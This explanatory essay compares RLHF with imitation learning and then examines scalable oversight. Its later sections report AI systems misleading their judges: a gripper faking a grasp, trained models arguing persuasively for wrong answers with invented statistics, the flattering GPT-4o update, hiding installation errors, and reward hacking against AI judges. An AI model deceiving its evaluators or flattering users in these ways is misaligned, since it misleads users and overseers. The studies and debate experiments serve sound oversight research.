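Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because a ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so the 33,207 rankings contain roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

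About 40 contractors wrote the examples and ranked the answers. They were non-experts in that they couldn't program a reward, and the researchers generally told them to skip questions that needed expertise they lacked. But OpenAI chose them partly for how often their rankings agreed with the researchers' and partly for how well they answered sensitive prompts.

### Two baselines

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. But nobody had trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, so much of this improvement could have come from training InstructGPT on written examples.

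A fairer test of human feedback is to compare InstructGPT with the model trained only to copy the written examples, and labellers preferred InstructGPT in that comparison too. Ouyang and colleagues chart this improvement and describe it as significant, but the percentages they highlight compare InstructGPT with GPT-3. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so InstructGPT had not merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it.

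The comparison still favours InstructGPT in one respect, because it was trained much more on the kind of request used in the test. The test prompts came from customers, as did 80% of the prompts for the rankings and all of those for reinforcement learning, but only 11% of those for the written examples. This difference may account for some of InstructGPT's advantage.

Contractors also wrote less than the number of training examples implies. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they often wrote one instruction with several worked cases, which the researchers recombined into several training examples. Half of the answers to contractors' own prompts were 18 tokens or shorter. Even so, the model trained on the written examples did better than versions of GPT-3 trained on about a million examples from public collections of language tasks.

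The published results compare InstructGPT with other models, not with the contractors' own answers. They show that training on comparisons can improve a model that imitates people's written examples, but not that the resulting model outperforms those people.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compared Anthropic's chat models with people. Anthropic hired well-reviewed freelance writers to compose nearly ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant's last reply from each conversation and had each model write 17 replacements. For the comparison, they used the replacement that the reward model ranked in the middle, so the models did not benefit from best-of-n sampling. Crowdworkers preferred the main model's replies to the writers' 56% of the time. For a model trained only to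 be helpful, the figure was 51%.

The writers had chosen the questions, and the researchers thought many were too easy. Some of the writers' replies were also weak. One about fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, began "I don't know exactly how it works". The researchers expected their models to be much less useful than a skilled human assistant. The writers had produced these conversations for the test, so they served as a human benchmark, not as the models' demonstrators.

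### Is a copy limited by its best writer?

Meta collected 27,540 written examples for its chat model, Llama 2-Chat, and then more than a million comparisons. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) say in *Llama 2* that many of them initially preferred written examples, because each one carries more information than a comparison, but later changed their minds.

Even skilled annotators write very differently from one another, and a model that copies them all learns to copy their worst answers too. Touvron and colleagues write that its performance is also "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". People are arguably more consistent when comparing answers than when writing them, so a reward model soon learns to give bad answers low scores. During training, a model may also write something that none of the annotators would have thought of but that they can still recognise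 as good. The researchers compare this to appreciating art without being an artist.

The argument about bad answers is plausible, but RLHF isn't the only way to avoid them. Lowering the sampling temperature let some of the chess networks play better than the best players they learned from, though it didn't make summaries by models trained to imitate Reddit users better than the users' own.

RLHF seems to have an advantage over simply lowering the temperature. Touvron and colleagues gave their models 10 factual and 10 creative prompts and sampled 25 answers to each at a range of temperatures. After RLHF, the answers to each factual question stayed similar even at high temperatures, while the poems and stories remained varied. Lowering the temperature for every prompt would have made the poems more alike as well.

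The claim about consistency is harder to assess, because Touvron and colleagues don't measure how consistently people write, and comparisons are noisy too. Their reward model for helpfulness predicted 81% of choices correctly when annotators called one answer significantly better, but only 55% when they called the difference negligible or were unsure.

Meta decided to concentrate on comparisons after a small check. Its researchers examined 180 examples by hand, comparing annotators' answers with those of a model trained only to imitate such answers. To their surprise, the model's answers were often competitive, and they concluded that annotators' time might be better spent on comparisons. But the check involved no RLHF, so it shows only that a model trained by imitation can come close to matching the people it imitates.

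Touvron and colleagues posit that RLHF is fundamentally what allows language models to write better than human annotators at some tasks, but they did not isolate the effect in an experiment. They cite two studies of ChatGPT, at least one of which tested it on labelling text rather than writing. They also show that successive versions of Llama 2-Chat produced fewer bad answers, but they measured this with reward scores, which the training was designed to raise.

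### How much did RLHF add to chat products?

A few months before Llama 2, Christiano played down the commercial importance of RLHF. He wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that "Imitation learning works nearly as well" for the products of the time, and that developers could fix many obvious problems in cruder ways.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the essay appeared, replied that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He also doubted that other companies would soon have developed RLHF anyway, arguing that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own system between the two releases. He didn't count Anthropic, because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

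Christiano answered with a closer comparison, between two models OpenAI had recently released. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised learning and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. He had seen head-to-head tests suggesting a real but modest difference between them. In a footnote added much later, he said he still thought RLHF was great, but that people overestimate its effect on how systems behave compared with the training developers would otherwise have used.

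Habryka and Christiano disagreed partly because Habryka was comparing ChatGPT with GPT-3, while Christiano was comparing RLHF with good imitation. As with InstructGPT, only Christiano's comparison isolates what human feedback adds, but evidence from two commercial models is weak because OpenAI may have changed other things between them.

Results from a Meta project, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), seemed to support Christiano. The researchers trained a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 written examples, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of commercial chat models. They liked LIMA's answer at least as much in 65% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, 58% with Google's Bard and 43% with GPT-4.

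Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Later training mainly teaches it what style and format to use with people, which takes few examples. In a test with a smaller model, they found that better and more varied examples helped, while adding more of the same kind might not.

LIMA's percentages count ties in its favour, so people strictly preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The models also had different pretraining, so the results don't show how much RLHF contributed to any of them. LIMA might have improved with RLHF too.

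Human preferences also helped select LIMA's examples. The researchers took 400 of them from highly rated questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and used the top answer only if users' votes gave it a score of at least 10. LIMA shows that a model can do well by copying a small number of excellent answers, but finding those answers took some of the same kind of judgement that RLHF uses.

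### Starting from the same model

Dubois, Li and colleagues (*AlpacaFarm*, 2023) trained several versions of one 7-billion-parameter model to isolate the effect of human feedback. They first had it copy 10,000 examples, then collected human comparisons of its answers to another 10,000 instructions. The table shows how often crowdworkers preferred each version to text-davinci-003. Most results have a standard error of less than 2 percentage points.

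| Training after pretraining | Preferred to text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| 52,000 examples | 40.7% |
| 10,000 examples | 44.3% |
| 10,000 examples, then copying the preferred answers | 37.9% |
| 10,000 examples, then best of 1,024 answers | 50.7% |
| 10,000 examples, then reinforcement learning | 55.1% |

Copying examples raised the win rate by 38 points, and reinforcement learning added another 11. This fits Christiano's view that imitation accounts for most of the improvement. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people would prefer the final model to the one trained only on examples about 61% of the time, a modest advantage.

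Those 11 points matter more for whether a model can exceed its demonstrations, because text-davinci-003 had written the examples. The model trained to copy those examples lost to text-davinci-003, while the version trained on human feedback beat it. Neither adding more examples nor copying the answers that people had preferred closed the gap, so the benefit depended on using a reward model.

The demonstrator was an AI system, though, and the crowdworkers who judged the result came from the same pool as those who had supplied the feedback. The crowdworkers also liked long answers. The copy's answers averaged 278 characters, and reinforcement learning more than doubled their length. In one example, it turned a list of five causes of stress into a list with an explanation of each. Some readers would find that more helpful, but a model can also lengthen answers by padding them.

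*A Long Way to Go* (2023) measures how much of the improvement from RLHF comes from length. The researchers grouped answers by length and checked whether the reward still rose within each group. On questions from WebGPT and one other dataset, longer answers explained 70% to 90% of the increase in reward. The share was smaller for technical questions, probably because the answers were already close to the length limit before RLHF. These figures are for the reward model's scores, so they don't show that people's preferences depended on length to the same extent. For the Reddit summaries, where researchers studied people's preferences, length explained about a third of the model's lead over a copy.

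A developer with a limited budget must also choose between paying for examples and paying for comparisons. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, tested different mixtures in more than 1,000 training runs, on summaries, helpfulness, following precise instructions and school mathematics. With fewer than 1,000 items, examples alone worked best. With more, it usually helped to spend a larger share of the budget on comparisons. On three of the four tasks, models trained on 5,000 items, a quarter of them examples, did about as well as models trained on 20,000 items, three quarters of them examples.

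Training on comparisons alone worked poorly, especially in mathematics. The original model often gave an answer without any working, so the comparisons contained little good reasoning to learn from. Spending a tenth of the budget on examples largely fixed this. Raghavendra and colleagues trained models of under 10 billion parameters directly on the comparisons, with methods such as DPO, so a full RLHF system might need a different mix of examples and comparisons. In these tests they assumed that an example and a comparison cost the same, but when they used an AI model to produce the mathematics data, a comparison cost about half as much as an example.

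These experiments support Meta's decision to move from examples to comparisons once it had a reasonable number of examples, but not dropping examples entirely.

### Who gives the feedback now

Companies publish little about how they collect feedback. Raghavendra and colleagues note that the makers of leading models usually don't disclose what they pay for human annotation. This makes it hard to tell what share of the feedback still comes from people, but the companies' own documents show that it has several sources.

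Companies still use crowdworkers. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it hired workers through data platforms to choose between answers, assess safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Specialists help where a crowdworker might miss a mistake. For HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in May 2025, 262 physicians helped write criteria for good answers. OpenAI said the same month that it had also used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in a ChatGPT update, which may have made the chatbot more flattering.

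HealthBench's criteria form a *rubric*, a list of things that an answer should or shouldn't include, each worth some number of points. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for recommending emergency care and 3 for asking when the pain began, and deduct 4 for suggesting a dangerous dose. An AI model checks an answer against each item and adds up the points. HealthBench uses the total to test models, but a developer can also use such a total as a reward, so that one specialist's work can guide thousands of practice attempts. But a rubric is a reward function in ordinary language, so whoever writes it has to anticipate what could go wrong, as with a reward written in code.

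AI judges can also compare whole answers. Anthropic introduced this approach for Claude in 2022 as *Constitutional AI*, in which a model chooses between answers according to a written list of principles. When Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, it said Claude used it to create training conversations and rank possible answers. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a similar approach for Kimi K2, released in July 2025. On tasks without a checkable answer, the model compared its own answers using rubrics.

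AI judges are attractive because they are cheap and agree with people fairly well. In AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 matched the majority of three human judges 65% of the time, about as often as another person did. Feedback from a set of simulated judges cost about a fiftieth as much as human feedback. Despite GPT-4's agreement with people, its feedback was less useful for training. The model that learned from it won 50% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, while the model that learned from human feedback won 55%.

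A developer can also use a small amount of human feedback to generate much more feedback. *ALMA* (2024) describes a model trained on 5,000 written examples, 4,000 judgements and a large amount of material that the model generated itself. It came close to Llama 3 Instruct, for which Meta had used millions of human annotations. The 4,000 judgements still mattered because they were used to train the model that judged everything else.

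People therefore do less of the judging, but they still write the principles and rubrics that AI judges apply, and those judges have usually been trained on human preferences. If the people involved share a blind spot, an AI judge may repeat it.

### Answers that a machine can check

For some tasks, a computer can judge an answer without a model of human preferences. It can check the answer to a mathematics problem against the known solution, run a program on test cases, or use a proof checker to verify each step of a proof.

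DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used such checks to train R1-Zero, which it released in January 2025. The model received rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because it was worried about reward hacking. It also gave the model no written examples of reasoning after pretraining. On problems from a competition for American high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from about 16% to over 70%.

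The training method compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, the average is 0.25. The correct attempts score 0.75 above the average, so training makes them more likely, while the wrong ones score 0.25 below it and become less likely. The full method also rescales these differences. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from these scores. The Atari programs had the same problem in Montezuma's Revenge. Pretraining on human writing helps because it makes the model likely to solve at least some problems at the start.

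R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek began training the main R1 model on thousands of written examples. At the end of training, it used automatic checks for reasoning and reward models to make answers more helpful and less harmful. Automatic checks had replaced human comparisons for mathematics and much of programming, but not for qualities a computer can't verify.

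This matters for interpreting superhuman results in mathematics and code. A system that proves a theorem no person could prove has exceeded human demonstrations. But if it learned by having its answers checked automatically, its success is closer to that of a game-playing program trained on the true score than to the backflip. It shows that reinforcement learning can exceed demonstrations when the reward is reliable, as games had already shown, but not that people's judgements can provide an equally reliable reward.

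Automatic checking is an extreme case of the generation-verification gap, which Swamy and colleagues used to explain why reward models help. Finding a proof may take years, but a computer can check a formal proof quickly, and neither fatigue nor good writing affects the result. A person comparing two essays lacks these advantages, and may find it almost as hard to judge which argument is better as to write the better one.

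Even with automatic checks, people choose the problems, write the tests and translate theorems into a form that a proof checker can read. A weak test can reward a bad answer. If a programmer tests a sorting function on only three lists, a model can pass by memorising the three sorted results. A proof checker closes most such loopholes in the proof itself, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

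## When the judges are mistaken

Unlike a proof checker, people sometimes approve of work that only looks right, and RLHF then trains the system to produce more of it.

Early in the method's history, in 2017, OpenAI trained a robot to grasp objects by having a person judge video of its attempts. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

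The person knew what a successful grasp was and only needed a better view. Other mistakes come from a lack of time or knowledge. The labellers who rewarded copied sentences in 2019, for example, could see the whole text but may have been saving time.

### More convincing, but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They used two tasks with known answers, so they could check the judges' verdicts as well as the model's answers.

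In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 judges were freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write their own tests and run the program. In both tasks, judges earned more for correct decisions.

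These judges did not supply the training reward. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
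|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than a coin toss. They tried at least as hard after RLHF, since they used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

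Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, for example by starting in favor of one choice and ending in favor of the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case, a judge cited made-up statistics as the reason for agreeing. Wrong programs also became harder to read, and some passed every test the judge had written.

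### How approval can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose a plain model is right 50% of the time, and judges accept 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. They then accept 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of its answers.

A persuasive model is right only 45% of the time. Judges still accept 90% of its right answers, but they also accept 60% of its wrong ones. Overall, they now accept 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 73.5% of its answers.

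| | Plain model | Persuasive model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 45% |
| Answers that judges approve | 50% | 73.5% |
| Approved answers that are correct | 90% | 55% |

Judges approve of the persuasive model's answers more often than the plain model's, but the persuasive model is not correct more often. If the plain model faithfully copied human demonstrators, researchers who looked only at approval would conclude that RLHF had outperformed the demonstrations. The plain model would have to be right 79% of the time to reach the same approval without fooling the judges any more often.

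Persuasiveness also weakens the incentive to be right. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises the plain model's chance of approval from 10% to 90%, but raises the persuasive model's only from 60% to 90%.

### A dispute about the evidence

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-examined the code behind the reading task. They found that the training software had cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could score only how plausible an argument sounded. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When they repeated the training, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

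They then gave the full passage to both networks, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. When they withheld the missing text again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. In the programming task, the software had also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but the researchers did not rerun that experiment.

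Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique. They said that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts. They had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. They stood by their claim that the deception was unintended, but accepted that where to draw the line was debatable.

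The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this result, because a company would normally make sure that a model could read the text it was answering questions about. But Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human judges. The judges in the original study had the passage and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. So the experiment is still useful evidence that people in a hurry can miss well-argued mistakes, even if it is not much help in estimating how often normal training produces them.

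*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later reported similar effects. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured, including empty rhetoric and *paltering* (misleading someone with literally true statements).

AI judges have the same weakness. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a model trained to satisfy three AI judges at once. The share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. A fourth judge not used in training also accepted more wrong answers, so the model had learned more than the quirks of the original three. In a small check, a judge that first committed to its own answer accepted only about 1% of wrong answers. But this remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem itself, which learning from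 preferences was meant to make unnecessary.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

Chandna and colleagues agree that training on feedback can reward misleading behaviour, and say it has already done so in commercial systems, through training on ratings from users rather than paid labellers.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case. On 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

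OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' ratings. A thumbs-down is often a useful sign that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It called this an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, so how much the ratings contributed is uncertain.

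OpenAI's tests before the release also relied on what users liked. The company's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who assessed the model's behaviour by talking to it, said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

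These users may have been right about what they enjoyed. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may like an enthusiastic yes, give it a thumbs-up, and regret quitting a month later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The testers were better judges in this case because they assessed the model's behaviour in general rather than whether one reply had pleased them.

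### Judges who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical theory of problems like the one with the gripper. In its model, the policy has full information about the situation, but the judge sees only part of it. The judge forms a belief about the rest and prefers whichever behaviour seems better on average under that belief.

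In one example, an assistant installs software and the judge reads a log of the results. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages, so an empty log might mean that the installation failed and the assistant hid the error, or that the assistant never tried to install the software.

Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 points, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −8 because the user doesn't know there is anything to fix. If the judge thinks there is only a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure, the empty log seems to be worth 0.1 × (−8) = −0.8. That looks much better than the honest error message at −5, so RLHF teaches the assistant to hide its failures. The honest message would look better only if the judge put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/8, or 62.5%.

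The general result follows from a simple identity. For any policy, averaged over everything it might do:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Overestimation is how much the judge overrates the behaviour, and underestimation is how much the judge underrates it. With enough comparisons, standard RLHF finds the policy with the highest apparent value. If this isn't the policy with the highest true value, it looks better than the truly best policy but is worth less. By the identity, the judge must then overestimate it more than the truly best policy, underestimate it less, or both.

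Lang and colleagues call the first case *deceptive inflation*, as with the gripper and the hidden errors. They call the second *overjustification*, which means doing a worse job so that the judge can see the work being done. For example, a sceptical judge might assume that a silent installation never happened, so the assistant learns to print a long log that the judge would rather not read. The proof assumes that what the judge sees depends only on what happened, with no random noise.

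In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, compares the two cases to a child who has to clean the house but wants to go out and play. Deceptive inflation is sweeping the dirt under the couch. Overjustification is carrying the broom through the living room, where the parents are trying to watch television, so that they notice. Emmons says the definitions deliberately leave out what the system is thinking. A system can learn by trial and error to hide its mistakes, without any idea that it is deceiving someone.

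One possible remedy is to give the learning algorithm a description of what the judge could see and probably believed about the rest. This correction led to the best behaviour in three of four small simulations where standard RLHF chose the wrong behaviour, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. The correction can't always work, because two different goals may lead a judge with a limited view to make the same choices. It also requires a good description of the judge's beliefs, which would be hard to get for real people and complicated tasks. The white lines in the gripper experiment avoided this difficulty by improving the judge's view.

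### When the tasks outgrow the judges

A better view of the work is not enough if the judge can't understand it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike graphs AI progress against task difficulty. As AI improves, it can do harder tasks, but the difficulty of tasks people can reliably evaluate stays the same. Leike expects RLHF to start failing once AI passes that limit.

Leike still thinks evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, but evaluation can be too hard for people to do reliably. If a model writes an entire code base, a person will probably miss some of the bugs, even though finding them takes less skill than writing the code.

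Leike proposes having AI help with the evaluation. A second model points to a suspicious line and gives an input that makes the program fail, so the person only has to check that one claim. In principle, developers could repeat this process, using assistants that people can evaluate to help train more capable ones. Leike acknowledges that it is hard to know when to trust an assistant whose work people can't check directly.

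Leike suggests testing such help by planting a subtle flaw in a good answer and measuring how often people find it with and without the assistant. In an experiment with summaries, people found more flaws when they could read a model's criticisms. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than those a model learns to hide through training.

### Specialists and smaller questions

The simplest response is to replace the judges with specialists. Specialists paid more attention than WebGPT's judges to accuracy and completeness, and OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that its users had not reported. But specialists are expensive, and relying on them means giving up on teaching by non-experts in the third sense, people who can't judge the work as a specialist would. It also fails when a task covers more fields than any one specialist knows.

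*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes dividing such a task among several specialists. They provide *complementary labels*, which mark an answer as wrong without identifying the right one. A heart specialist, for example, might be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. With enough of these labels, the researchers could estimate an AI system's accuracy without knowing all the correct answers. They also used the labels to improve the design of AI systems. This method lets people help judge a task they could not judge alone, but each of them still has to be an expert in something.

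Non-experts can also benefit when software breaks a judgement into parts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checking model that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each and selects useful quotations. They tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The human checkers were online workers with no particular skill in fact-checking.

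The people's majority vote was correct on 80.6% of the sentences, while the AI model was correct on 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, people did better, at 71.3% to the model's 60.5%. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the model raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then gave people different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. Search results and quotations alone raised the overall accuracy to 91.3%. If the model handled the same sentences as before, people must have judged 85% of the difficult ones correctly. Showing them the model's verdict, explanation and confidence led them to trust the model too much. The researchers didn't test how much of the improvement came from splitting up the sentences and how much from finding the evidence.

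As people improved at the task with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the kinds of help that steered them towards a verdict became harmful.

### When help doesn't help

Other experiments have been less encouraging. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people answer difficult questions by talking to a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. The participants knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

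In a second study, people researched the model's answers online, some with guidance from the model and some without. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. People who expect a system to be right may notice the evidence that supports it and overlook the rest.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people talking to a model had done better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations were less likely to get the answer right. Much of the earlier success could have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it offers little help with judging a more knowledgeable system.

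### Debate

Researchers often compare debate, in which two AI systems defend different answers, to *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate and consultancy on claims about COVID-19. Their 68 judges were members of the public, half with mainstream views of the disease and half with sceptical ones. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy slightly lowered it, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy was most harmful when a judge started with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of those judgements were still right at the end.

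The debaters in that study had reference sources to quote from, which may have mattered. Earlier experiments mostly found that debate helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked, and gave mixed results otherwise.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gave the debaters no such advantage. The topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

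This is some of the best evidence that help can improve the judgement of people who lack the knowledge to judge alone. But judging by the percentages, the group seems to have had about 92 people, so the final score of 57.6% is only about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. Combining several people's answers after the debate, with more weight for confident ones, gave 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy.

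Debate was less reliable with AI judges. When the researchers gave the judges no prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Developers therefore can't assume that a format that helps people will also help AI judges used in their place.

These experiments measured single judgements. In RLHF, a policy may train against the same judge for thousands of steps and learn to exploit its weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using mathematics problems and a weaker AI model as the judge. One copy of the policy wrote a solution, and in the debate version another copy criticised it. The solver received a higher reward when the judge accepted the solution, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge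 rejected it.

Without the critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability probably matters more than the two extra points, because on a task with no known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

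Judges often accept wrong answers, an error that a critic is well placed to correct. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), this made up at least 70% of the judges' errors in 14 of 20 test conditions. But critics can also mislead judges. Kenton and colleagues found in early runs that the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. They had to limit criticisms to 150 words, which leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake.

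One experiment used an AI model as the judge, and in the other, Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters to persuade human judges. Neither experiment shows whether people would still benefit from a debate between systems trained to persuade them.
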